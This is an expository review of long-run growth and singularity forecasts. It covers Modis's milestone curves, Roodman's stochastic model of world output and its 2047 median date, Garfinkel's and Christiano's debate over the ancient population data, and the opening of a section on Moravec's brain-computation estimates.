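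Modis has since decided that it came early. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, and expects the next one in 2050–2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023 and expects the next one around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing.

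The new list shows how much such lists depend on who compiles them. It moves fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to 300,000, which reverses their order. It also drops two other milestones from the same period. Modis admits that choosing milestones is subjective and says that he checked his choices against the views of Nobel laureates and other sources.

Modis supports the S-curve with an analogy to cream mixing into coffee. The cup is simple to describe before and after the cream mixes in, and most complex in between, when it is full of swirls. He thinks society may be near that middle stage. But the coffee settles down because nothing new enters the cup, while people keep receiving energy from the sun and having new ideas.

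The data give little support for a decline. The bell-shaped curve fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but all thirteen points used for the fit lie before its peak. The last five gaps in the list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent gap is also the shortest. The evidence for a slowdown is that the gaps no longer shrink as quickly as they did, and this depends on a few dates. Dating the AI milestone to the deep-learning advances of 2012 would make the last gap 17 years, almost exactly what Korotayev's equation requires. With Modis's date of 2023, the same equation would still have a singularity, but in about 2053.

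Modis finds further support in population growth. On his curve, the yearly increase in population peaked in 1997, some 23 to 25 years before the peak in complexity. That gap is about the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute, though he says this doesn't prove causation. The match also depends on the date of the AI milestone, since that date fixes the last point before the peak in complexity.

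The two curves now give quite different predictions. Continuing Korotayev's equation from the Internet in 1995 gives further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the end of 2026, while Modis's curve has only one between 1995 and 2050. It is hard to test these predictions by counting milestones, because neither Korotayev nor Modis gives a rule for recognising one when it happens. Modis himself changed his count after the fact, from none since 1995 to one in 2023.

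## Roodman's model of world output: a median date of 2047

Figures for world output avoid the problem of choosing milestones, and Roodman used them to build the most rigorous model in this literature.

Roodman meant the model as a check on a conventional forecast. Population growth is slowing, and income per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Countries that grew faster seem to have been catching up. These facts suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. Roodman calls this an inside view, because it starts from the details of the case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts improve when people add an outside view, which is based on how similar cases turned out. There is only one world economy, so Roodman looked at how its growth rate has changed over 12,000 years.

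### From $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion

Roodman chose gross world product (GWP) over population because he thinks output is a better guide to how much a society can innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with a GWP of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. This assumes 4 million people living on $400 a year each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The series ends in 2019 with 7.6 billion people and a GWP of $73.6 trillion. Output doubled between fifteen and sixteen times over that period, and the last doubling took 19 years.

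Roodman started his data series in 10,000 BCE partly because earlier figures are even more conjectural. He also suspects that technology spread differently before people had language, which he thinks emerged 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before that, a better handaxe might have spread no faster than its maker's descendants.

The early figures are still very uncertain, so Roodman gave the oldest ones a third of the weight of modern ones. Garfinkel later challenged him on how much the early figures can support.

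### Adding chance to the curve

If growth depends on the size of the economy, a shock has lasting effects. A plague that shrinks output also slows the growth that follows, which delays everything after it. Most earlier forecasters fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated deviations from it as errors with no effect on later growth.

Kremer came closer to capturing this, because he predicted growth in each period from the population at its start. But he added a separate random error to each period, whatever its length, which Roodman points out is inconsistent. If a decade is split into two five-year steps, the first error changes the starting point of the second step, so the result differs from a single ten-year step with one error. This matters for data as unevenly spaced as Roodman's, where the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

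He found a solution in the mathematics that economists use to price stock options, in which small shocks arrive at every instant. His equation is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is output, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term with s is the hyperbolic growth equation, and B is its growth exponent. The constant δ is slightly negative in the fit and represents a slow loss of productive capacity, such as forgotten knowledge. In the last term, dW is a random shock that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

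The best fit has a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, output has to grow about 3.5-fold for its growth rate to double, whereas in Kremer's model, with B = 1, population only has to double. A version with steady exponential growth fits the data far worse.

Y^(−B) falls steadily to zero on a smooth hyperbola. In Roodman's model, it still tends to fall at a nearly constant pace, but with random ups and downs that shrink as it approaches zero. Shocks can therefore delay the explosion of a large economy but are very unlikely to prevent it.

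### Simulated histories

Roodman simulates histories by starting world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and running his equation forward with random shocks. Of the first twenty paths he shows, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by the year 5000. He imagines that in a history that explodes early, somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed.

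He then simulated 10,000 paths, using slightly different constants for each to reflect the uncertainty of the fit. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these paths. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history that he has seen, though he jokes that this counts for little.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, but in the model, starting from output in 2019, the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. The median year for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

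Those 16 years measure only how precisely the data determine the median, and leave out the effect of chance events in the coming decades. With the constants fixed at their best estimates, chance alone spreads 95% of the explosions from about 2038 to 2062. A range for the date of the explosion must include both kinds of uncertainty, which makes it roughly 20 years either way.

When the model starts from 10,000 BCE, its median explosion year is 1527. No explosion happened then, but the date has a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

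### Other data, other dates

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the series. He calculated the dates and standard errors below starting from output in 2019, and the last column starting from the beginning of each series.

| Series begins | Figures after 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Standard error | Chance of never exploding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years | 98% |
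| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years | 1 in 6 billion |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row because yearly figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which could make high output seem to lead to slow growth and push B down. His reasoning is sound enough, but choosing that row moves the date from 2073 to 2047. Using fewer modern figures also gives less weight to the decades that fit the model worst.

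The first row implies that, if the model is right about the whole million years, the human economy had only about a 2% chance of ever taking off. Roodman offers two explanations for this strange result. Either only people in one of the rare histories where the economy took off would be around to fit such a model, or the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

The date is less sensitive to errors in the ancient figures, at least if the errors are all in the same direction. When Roodman cut the oldest figures to about a third of their value, and more recent ones by less, the median moved to 2050. Raising them in the same proportions moved it to 2043. These tests don't cover errors that make output too high in one century and too low in the next, which could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

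When Roodman fits the equation to world population instead of output over the same period, the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He thinks the model suits population less well because it ignores income, and he attributes the late date to falling birth rates. His method estimates B at 0.56, about half of what Kremer got from population figures. When Roodman tested both methods on artificial histories with a known B, his estimates varied about a third as much as those from Kremer's method. That is good evidence for his method if history follows the equation, but the test assumes that it does.

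### Too fast, then too slow

Roodman also checked whether his model could have predicted the past. For 1820, he fitted it only to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from there. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than about 95% of the simulated values. He did the same for other dates from 1600 to 2019. Output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, even though those fits included data from the early growth of industry. All four values from 1990 onwards were low compared with the simulations.

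The fitted equation shows the same pattern. The third column of the table is the growth rate the equation gives for output at the start of each period, and the last column is the actual average over the period.

| Period | Output at the start | Growth from the equation | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | $1.6 billion | 0.016% a year | 0.005% a year |
| Year 1 to 200 | $78 billion | 0.16% | 0.06% |
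| 1700 to 1820 | $397 billion | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1870 to 1913 | $1.1 trillion | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960 to 1970 | $8.4 trillion | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990 to 2000 | $27 trillion | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010 to 2019 | $54 trillion | 6.0% | 3.6% |

High and low results come in runs, whereas they would follow one another at random if the equation were right. The runs are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, which gives some support to Hanson's view of industry as a separate era. The runs also make the forecast less certain than its range implies. The model treats the slow growth since 1990 as a series of unrelated shocks, so it predicts that growth will return to the curve at once.

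The model's recent misses would look worse if it were less volatile. Roodman chose the form of the random term because it keeps the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been. With his constants, the model's growth rate for a single year has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points at 2019's level of output, whereas yearly growth in his data has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. Under this model, a decade of 3.6% growth instead of 6% is only moderately unlikely, but with realistic volatility it would be strong evidence that growth no longer follows the curve.

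### What happens when technology is reinvested

Roodman argues that his model is more than curve-fitting because its equation is closely related to the standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow helped develop in the 1950s. In a common version of the standard model, the economy uses labour, capital, skills and technology to produce output. People consume most of the output and reinvest the rest in capital and skills. Labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so the economy eventually settles into steady growth.

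Roodman asks what happens if output also funds more technology and more workers. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input increases by an amount equal to output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as if the world had built a copy of its economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, because everyone can use the same idea. The first three rows of the table follow his example, and the last continues it.

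| Generation | Amount of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Output doubles every generation if technology is fixed, which is exponential growth, but with technology included it grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. If the reinvestment were continuous, this economy would have a B of exactly 0.5, so Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55 is close to what a simple theory would predict.

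But the example assumes that more output also brings more workers, which has not been true since the demographic transition. Roodman allows for this in a fuller version of the model, in which parents spend less on having children and more on educating them as technology improves. He gives people and skills equal weight in production and makes the two effects equal in size, so better education makes up for having fewer children. He says he chose the size arbitrarily. If education makes up for only part of the loss, the economy accelerates less.

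The date depends even more on how hard it is to find new ideas. A B of 0.55 implies that a given amount of research spending has bought about the same improvement in technology throughout history. Bloom and colleagues found that recent returns in the United States were much worse. Roodman adapted their calculation to his model and found that an economy that reinvests in everything tends to explode even with returns that poor. But by his conversion formula, their figures imply a B of only about 0.15. With growth at 3% a year, that would put the singularity more than 200 years away.

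### Explosion and collapse

In Roodman's fuller model, steady growth almost never happens unless it is assumed from the start. He shows this with two simulated economies that begin with plenty of people and little else. The first starts with stocks of technology, capital and skills of 0.03117 each, and it explodes after long near-stagnation. The second starts with 0.03107 of each, about 0.3% less, and slowly decays.

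Two centuries of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries seem to contradict this. Roodman answers that economists have no equally simple theory of why that growth has been so steady. He thinks the most plausible source is steady population growth, as Jones proposed, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a rising share of people doing research could have kept growth steady while population growth slowed. Ideas depend on the number of researchers, and Bloom and colleagues found research effort rising steeply.

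An unstable economy can also collapse. A fixed stock of natural resources does not prevent the explosion in Roodman's model, so he tried a version in which the stock renews itself by 0.1% a year and shrinks in proportion to output. At first resources accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the surge in output uses them up much faster than they can recover, and output falls to zero almost immediately.

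Resources have little weight in this economy, so losing half of them would reduce output by only about 7%. The collapse happens because they run out completely before anyone cuts back or finds a substitute. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, because his model fixes how much damage each unit of output does, while real people might switch to cleaner energy. But the simulation shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years, as the world economy has, without its output going to infinity.

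This is why Roodman interprets the infinity in his model as a warning of instability. Output could surge, plunge or follow a more complicated path, and the equation doesn't determine which.

### Removing the infinity but not the surge

Time lags are one reason real output cannot become infinite. In the example with four inputs, output reaches 4 after one generation because the economy reinvests only once. If it reinvested continuously at the same rate, output would become infinite by the end of that generation. Roodman thinks the continuous version may be a good enough approximation when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour.

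Growth can still accelerate despite delays. In the example, output rises from 1 to 1,764 in three steps, even if each step takes a whole generation. Delays limit how fast the economy can grow, but that limit could be far above today's 3% a year.

Energy is a firmer limit, since the economy ultimately depends on what the sun and the earth's interior supply. His equation also leaves out people's choices about how much to consume and invest, which would probably change if growth became extremely fast. These limits cap output, but they do not rule out a large surge before it reaches the cap.

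### The 2047 curve against output since 2019

Roodman posted the technical paper as a preprint in May 2026, with June 2020 still on its title page. The data still end in 2019, so the new version does not test the forecast against what has happened since. The median is still 2047. The chance of no explosion, starting from 10,000 BCE, is now about 1 in 6 billion instead of the 1 in 100 million in his 2020 blog post, but this makes no practical difference.

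We can make that comparison with Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047, which reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. These two points imply that output is proportional to 1/τ^1.79, where τ is the number of years until 2047, so the curve's growth rate is 1.79/τ. Roodman extended his own series after 2010 with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), so newer IMF figures are a fair comparison. The 2024 rate comes from The Sofia Globe's *IMF October 2025 World Economic Outlook* (2025), and the later ones come from Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

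| Year | Growth on the 2047 curve | Actual or forecast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| 2026 | 8.5% | 3.1% (forecast) |
| 2027 | 8.9% | 3.4% (forecast) |

When Roodman published, the world economy was growing at less than half the rate the curve required, and output has since fallen further below the curve. On the curve, output in 2026 should be about $135 trillion in 1990 dollars. If output had grown by 3.5% a year since 2019, which is generous given the pandemic recession of 2020, it would be about $94 trillion, or 30% below the curve. Part of that gap already existed in 2019, when the curve was nearly 10% above actual output. To rejoin the curve by 2037, the world economy would have to grow by more than 16% a year from 2026 to 2037.

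The shortfall barely changes the model's forecast, which depends on the level of output and not on the recent growth rate. With the same constants and a starting point of $94 trillion in 2026, the median moves only from 2047 to about 2050. Refitting the constants would probably move it further. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, B was 0.60 and the median was 2031. Adding the data through 2019 lowered B to 0.55 and made the median 16 years later. The predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019, so its date has receded almost as fast as time has passed, much like the dates that Johansen and Sornette got from population.

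Starting from actual growth of 3.1% a year, with a B of 0.55, gives a later date of 2085, about 59 years away. That is still in this century, but it requires growth to start accelerating now, which it has not done for several decades. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's who published code for rerunning the model, later examined this problem in his work on explosive growth.

Roodman recognised in 2020 that growth had been slower and steadier than his model predicts. He noted that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, and that this one might be permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". Growth since then has not shown which. Investment in AI is now large enough to affect world output, but in 2026 it mainly offset the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF sees the world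 economy as neither simply slowing nor accelerating. On a curve with the same exponent, even a singularity in 2063, the late end of Roodman's range, would require growth of almost 5% a year by now.

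## Garfinkel's challenge: what the ancient figures rest on

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman fitted different equations, but most of their figures for the ancient world ultimately come from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Garfinkel examined these figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which he posted in September 2020. He agreed that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. If growth sped up once and then stayed exponential, there is no hyperbola to extend to a finite date.

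### One atlas behind many series

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) traces the main datasets to their sources. The table shows where each dataset's ancient figures come from.

| Series | Ancient population | Ancient income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | The atlas, back to 10,000 BC | – |
| De Long, used by Hanson | Kremer's figures | Worked out from population growth |
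| Maddison | Mostly the atlas before 1500 | Close to subsistence |
| HYDE 3.2, a database of past population and land use | Almost identical to the atlas | – |
| Roodman | 4 million in 10,000 BCE, the atlas's figure | $400 a year |

Early world output is therefore a guess at population multiplied by an assumed income per person. If that income is constant, output grows exactly as fast as population, so the output series adds no evidence about growth. De Long instead estimated early incomes from population growth, using the positive relationship he found between the two from about 1850 to 1950. If a population guess overstates growth, his method also overstates income, so the same error enters the output figures twice.

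The shared ancestry also weakens one of Kremer's checks. He got nearly the same slope from other historians' population series, but very few of the series are independent. Newberry finds that compilers usually make small changes to earlier estimates, which are themselves adjusted versions of still earlier ones. McEvedy and Jones, for example, relied heavily on work from 1948.

### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

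The economic historian Timothy Guinnane gives the fullest account of the atlas's methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones were frank about how little they knew. Guinnane quotes their joke: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet their population figures go back to 400 BC.

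The compilers sometimes started from the first reliable census and worked backwards. This can work well with records of births, deaths and migration, but few countries have such records for earlier centuries. They also borrowed growth rates from places that seemed similar. In their figures, Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and the population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000 in 35% of the countries with figures for both. Elsewhere they judged how many people a certain kind of economy could support, so anyone who uses their population figures to measure economic success is partly measuring the compilers' opinions. According to Newberry, they used the density of modern gorilla populations as a guide for the time before 10,000 BC.

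Guinnane is mainly concerned with economists who compare countries, whereas singularity forecasts use world totals. Errors for individual countries partly cancel in a world total if they are independent, but not if the compilers applied the same assumption everywhere. In one important case, the compilers applied an assumption about growth to the world total itself. McEvedy and Jones chose a low figure for the year 1, about 100 million below the one for the year 1000, partly because, they argued, it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve".

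The errors can be large. When Maddison revised the atlas using later research, he doubled its estimate of Peru's population in the year 1000 and raised its estimate for what is now the United States in 1500 by 125%. Some of the atlas's figures are wrong even for England, which has unusually good records. Guinnane reports that the atlas has the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year from 1650 to 1700, while a later reconstruction from births and deaths has it shrinking slightly. Guinnane's article appeared in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023, three years after Garfinkel's, and supports Garfinkel's criticism of the atlas.

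### One paragraph for 9,600 years

As far as Garfinkel could tell, all of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The figures from 4000 BC onward look more like a rule of thumb than measurements, because the population roughly doubles at each step. Kremer's table gives 7 million people in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC and 100 million in 500 BC.

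In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano pointed out that being wrong about the population in the year 1 by a factor of 1.5 would be enough to undermine conclusions about ancient acceleration. We can check this with Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table changes only the figure for the year 1. Its last column gives the exponent B of the growth curve that passes through all three points.

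| Population in the year 1 | Growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Growth, year 1 to 1500 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (1.5 times lower) | 0.033% a year | 0.088% a year | 0.39 |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.20 |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042% | 0.034% | −0.09 |

With Kremer's figure for the population in the year 1, growth after that year was 1.6 times as fast as before. If the true population was 1.5 times that figure, growth slowed instead. The two rates are equal if the population was 231 million, only 36% above Kremer's figure. Published estimates differ by more than that, since the figures Johansen and Sornette collected put the population at about 300 million around that time.

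These numbers are too uncertain to show whether B was slightly above zero before 1500, but they count against a B of 1. A hyperbola with B = 1 that passes through Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500 gives only 29 million people in the year 1. Kremer's estimate for that year would have to be almost six times too high, which is hard to believe because China and Rome both took censuses in that period, as Open Philanthropy notes. Doubling the population of 10,000 BC would raise the curve's figure for the year 1 to only about 55 million. Roodman's lower exponent of 0.55 still gives 77 million, less than half of Kremer's estimate.

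### A trend or a single step

In his own test of the population data, Garfinkel estimated B from 10,000 BC onwards, adding one data point at a time. B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750, although it was significantly less than 1 before then. When he gave long periods more weight, B was significantly positive for most of the record, but this depended mainly on the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without that period, B was again not significantly positive until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

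He also explained why fitting the whole record can't settle the matter. Any series with one large, lasting rise in its growth rate will give a positive B. Suppose a population averages 100 million and grows by 0.04% a year in one era, then averages 2 billion and grows by 1% a year in the next. Growth is exponential within each era. But the population is 20 times larger in the second era and its growth rate is 25 times as high, so a curve through the two averages has a B of about 1.07, almost exactly what Kremer's law would give, even though the growth rate rose only once.

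Garfinkel leaned towards what he called a phase transition, a fairly brief change from slow to fast economic growth. He wrote that most prominent economic historians prefer some version of this view. It also fits the geography better. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people, made little technical progress at the time. If more people meant more ideas, we would expect the breakthrough to have come in China. Kremer's model makes no predictions about individual countries, so it also leaves out much of what historians want to explain.

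Garfinkel thought energy was a good candidate for the cause of a phase transition. Before fossil fuels, people got most of their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them. Waterwheels could only drive machinery close by. These limits put a soft ceiling on output per person, which coal removed. But coal hardly mattered before the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel acknowledged, and growth had already sped up by then. He therefore favoured accounts in which trade first made England rich. In the economic historian Robert Allen's version, high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

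Roodman replied that economists' idea of "technology" already includes institutions and culture, since it covers everything that affects how much a society produces from given resources. A larger population might also try more kinds of institution. This makes Kremer's model harder to dismiss but also harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

Another economic historian, Anton Howes, suggested why the two views are hard to tell apart. Each invention gives a boost that fades as the invention reaches its last useful buyers. If the boosts come close together, total output appears to grow smoothly, and if they are far apart, it seems to stagnate. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would also barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Technology could therefore have accelerated for centuries without a visible effect on total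 output.

### Charcoal, bones and Chinese records

Garfinkel looked for evidence that did not depend on the atlas and found some in radiocarbon dates, which give the age of once-living material such as charcoal and bone. If far more remains date from one period than from another, even after correcting for the greater loss of older remains, more people probably lived in that period.

Most of the regional graphs he found show a sharp surge in population, then a leveling off or decline. The archaeologists often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. Average growth over the few thousand years around a surge was about as fast as the usual guesses for world growth between the years 1 and 1500. A hyperbola with B = 1 would not generally allow this, because world population was much smaller during the earlier surges and should have been growing much more slowly.

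Christiano did not trust this evidence. People who take up farming also change what they build, burn and throw away, so the number of remains can rise faster than the number of people. He also noticed that the supposed turning point differed by region, and suspected that the researchers had placed it wherever the graph began to rise. Random but continuous acceleration can also produce similar graphs. Garfinkel conceded that he didn't know how anyone had dated the start of intensive farming, and gave a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence was useless for choosing between the two views.

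He had read the growth rates off published graphs without analysing the radiocarbon dates himself, and he expected a more rigorous study by Alex Lintz to replace most of this part of his work. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly also measured prehistoric population growth from radiocarbon dates in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, and they describe the causes of that growth as still uncertain after decades of research.

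Genetic evidence was less useful. A reader pointed out that it measures "effective" population size, which reflects how diverse people's ancestry is. If one tribe wipes out another and takes its land, effective population can fall sharply even while the number of people rises. Garfinkel agreed that researchers probably can't use genetic data to work out how total population changed.

China has better written records than most places, and Christiano thought its population series was the only one in Garfinkel's review that could count as evidence on its own. In the atlas, China's population doubles between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, and Christiano cited figures that more than double again in the eighteenth century. He thought Roodman's model would fit the series better than separate exponentials, after allowing for noise. Garfinkel saw repeated surges that each ended. The eighteenth-century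 surge owed much to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. By one set of estimates, income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and industry shrank by half.

Falling income doesn't contradict Kremer's model, in which population growth uses up the gains from technology. But China's population grew by planting new crops from another continent on poor soil. Those crops were a one-time gain, so the growth is little evidence that more people produce more ideas. Even the Chinese figures are uncertain. Garfinkel recalled that in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time still differed by up to 15%.

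### Removing the bad data

Christiano accepted much of the criticism. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he agreed that the population estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make it impossible to say whether growth sped up before 1500. But he argued that discarding the ancient figures also removes evidence against continuous acceleration. In Kremer's figures, growth after the year 1 sped up far less than a steep hyperbola requires.

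That leaves growth over much longer periods and growth since 1500, and both show acceleration. Christiano treated the time before 10,000 BC, the time from then to 1500, and the time since 1500 as about equally informative, because he weighted each period by how many times output doubled, and a slow-growing economy takes thousands of years to double. He therefore counted the disputed changes between 10,000 BC and 1500 as only about a third of the evidence for choosing between continuous acceleration and separate eras.

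The years since 1500 are his best evidence. In Kremer's table, population growth rises over several centuries rather than in a single sudden jump, from 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.58% in the early nineteenth and 2.0% in the 1960s. Population grew about sevenfold between 1500 and 1960, and its growth rate rose about eightfold, which implies a B of about 1.07.

Garfinkel answered that a phase transition could take a few centuries, because industry spread unevenly around the world. That is plausible, but it makes his view much harder to test, since a transition that lasts for centuries looks like acceleration while it is under way. However, the same data give a B of about 0.2 before 1500 and about 1 afterwards. Even if both numbers are rough, the difference is hard to reconcile with a model with one fixed exponent.

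The two sides also disagreed about how inevitable the Industrial Revolution was. A reader argued that early modern China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire were advanced but didn't seem to be heading for one, so nobody could have forecast it from growth trends. Christiano thought China would probably have followed within a few centuries. He considered a 500-year delay normal random variation in a model like Roodman's. But if the trend allows delays of that size, it doesn't help much in predicting the century of an event that far ahead. The uncertainty shrinks as growth speeds up, so a forecaster today could do better, though only if the trend is real.

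### B above zero, and a model of the errors

Roodman's first objection was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel's "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" was that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But any positive B gives a finite date, so disproving the hypothesis counts only against Kremer's version. Garfinkel accepted this as "a completely valid criticism". He had focused on B = 1 partly because the radiocarbon graphs were too crude to test anything subtler.

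A lower exponent still implies a singularity, but a later one. If B had stayed at 0.2, the value estimated from Kremer's figures for the years before 1500, the singularity would be 167 years away at 3% growth. Forecasts for this century therefore depend on the steeper acceleration that appears only in the modern data.

Roodman also objected to vague claims that a curve "fits well". Anyone can write

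population = chosen curve + error

and the equation will hold for any curve at all, even the skyline of Manhattan, because the error makes up the difference. The claim becomes testable only with a statement of how the errors should behave. The usual assumption is that they average zero and that one error says nothing about the next. Suppose somebody fits an S-curve that goes flat in 1950, while the real population keeps rising. Every error after 1950 will then be positive, and the pattern gives the bad curve away.

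This is a fair demand, and Garfinkel admitted that he had never said what result would support the hypothesis. He then proposed a test. With accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic model of the errors, B should not be significantly below 0.5. The top of the range from his own regression up to 1700 is at that limit, though he had used a simpler model of the errors and did not trust the data. Roodman's model also has trouble meeting his own standard, because its errors come in runs. He also conceded that with data this bad, advanced mathematics might offer no more insight than an informal argument.

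He also objected to theories of separate eras because he knew of no simple set of equations that would produce such eras. Garfinkel pointed to existing growth models that produce a single transition. In one type, an economy has a farming sector and an industrial sector, and total growth speeds up once technology is good enough for industry to take over. Such a model can explain the last transition without implying that there will be another.

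### Where the argument ended

Garfinkel and Roodman still disagreed at the end of their exchange, but less than at the start. Garfinkel said he considered a phase transition about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth while the data remain so poor. He still thought there was less reason to expect explosive growth than people had supposed. Roodman was open to the idea that growth came in episodes, and said his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper was the radiocarbon research.

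Later reviews are also cautious. *A note on historical economic growth*, which revisits a claim from the blog series *Most Important Century*, says the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, but ambiguously. Newberry considers all long-run population estimates to be of "surprisingly poor" quality. The HYDE data show population roughly level before 10,000 BC, then rising slowly until about 1700 and sharply after that, but Newberry warns that this doesn't necessarily mean anything special happened at the turning points.

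Better ancient figures might not change Roodman's date much, because his median moved by only a few years when he cut or raised all the old figures together. They would matter more for deciding whether to use his curve at all. Christiano's conclusion from the historical record was "maybe, maybe not". He thought this was enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past, but he based his forecasts mostly on what was happening in technology.

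## Dates from computing power and from AI task lengths

Christiano's preference for forecasting from technology has a long history. Since the 1970s, several forecasters have ignored population and output and extended trends in computing power instead. These trends are usually exponential, so they have no date of their own. The forecaster gets a date by adding a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and working out when the trend will cross it:

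years left = doubling time × number of doublings to the threshold

If today's computers have a thousandth of the power needed, the gap is about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. At two years per doubling, it would close in about twenty years. Unlike the trend, the threshold is hard to measure, and nothing guarantees that anything important will happen when a computer crosses it.

### Moravec's retina

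The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

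1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled by neuron count and got 10 trillion. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. But in his 1998 paper he puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by those numbers would give only 1 trillion, a hundredth of his new estimate.

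Moravec also had to choose a price, because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost around $20 million and managed a few trillion instructions per second. If we take three trillion, computing had to become about 670,000 times cheaper, which is a little over 19 doublings. Moravec found that the doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He forecast that computing would be cheap enough in the 2020s. Counting from 1998, the doublings would finish in about 2017 if each took 12 months, 2027 if each took 18 months and 2037 if each took two years.

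His earlier forecasts were very different, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls with unusual frankness.

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories received | About 2000 |
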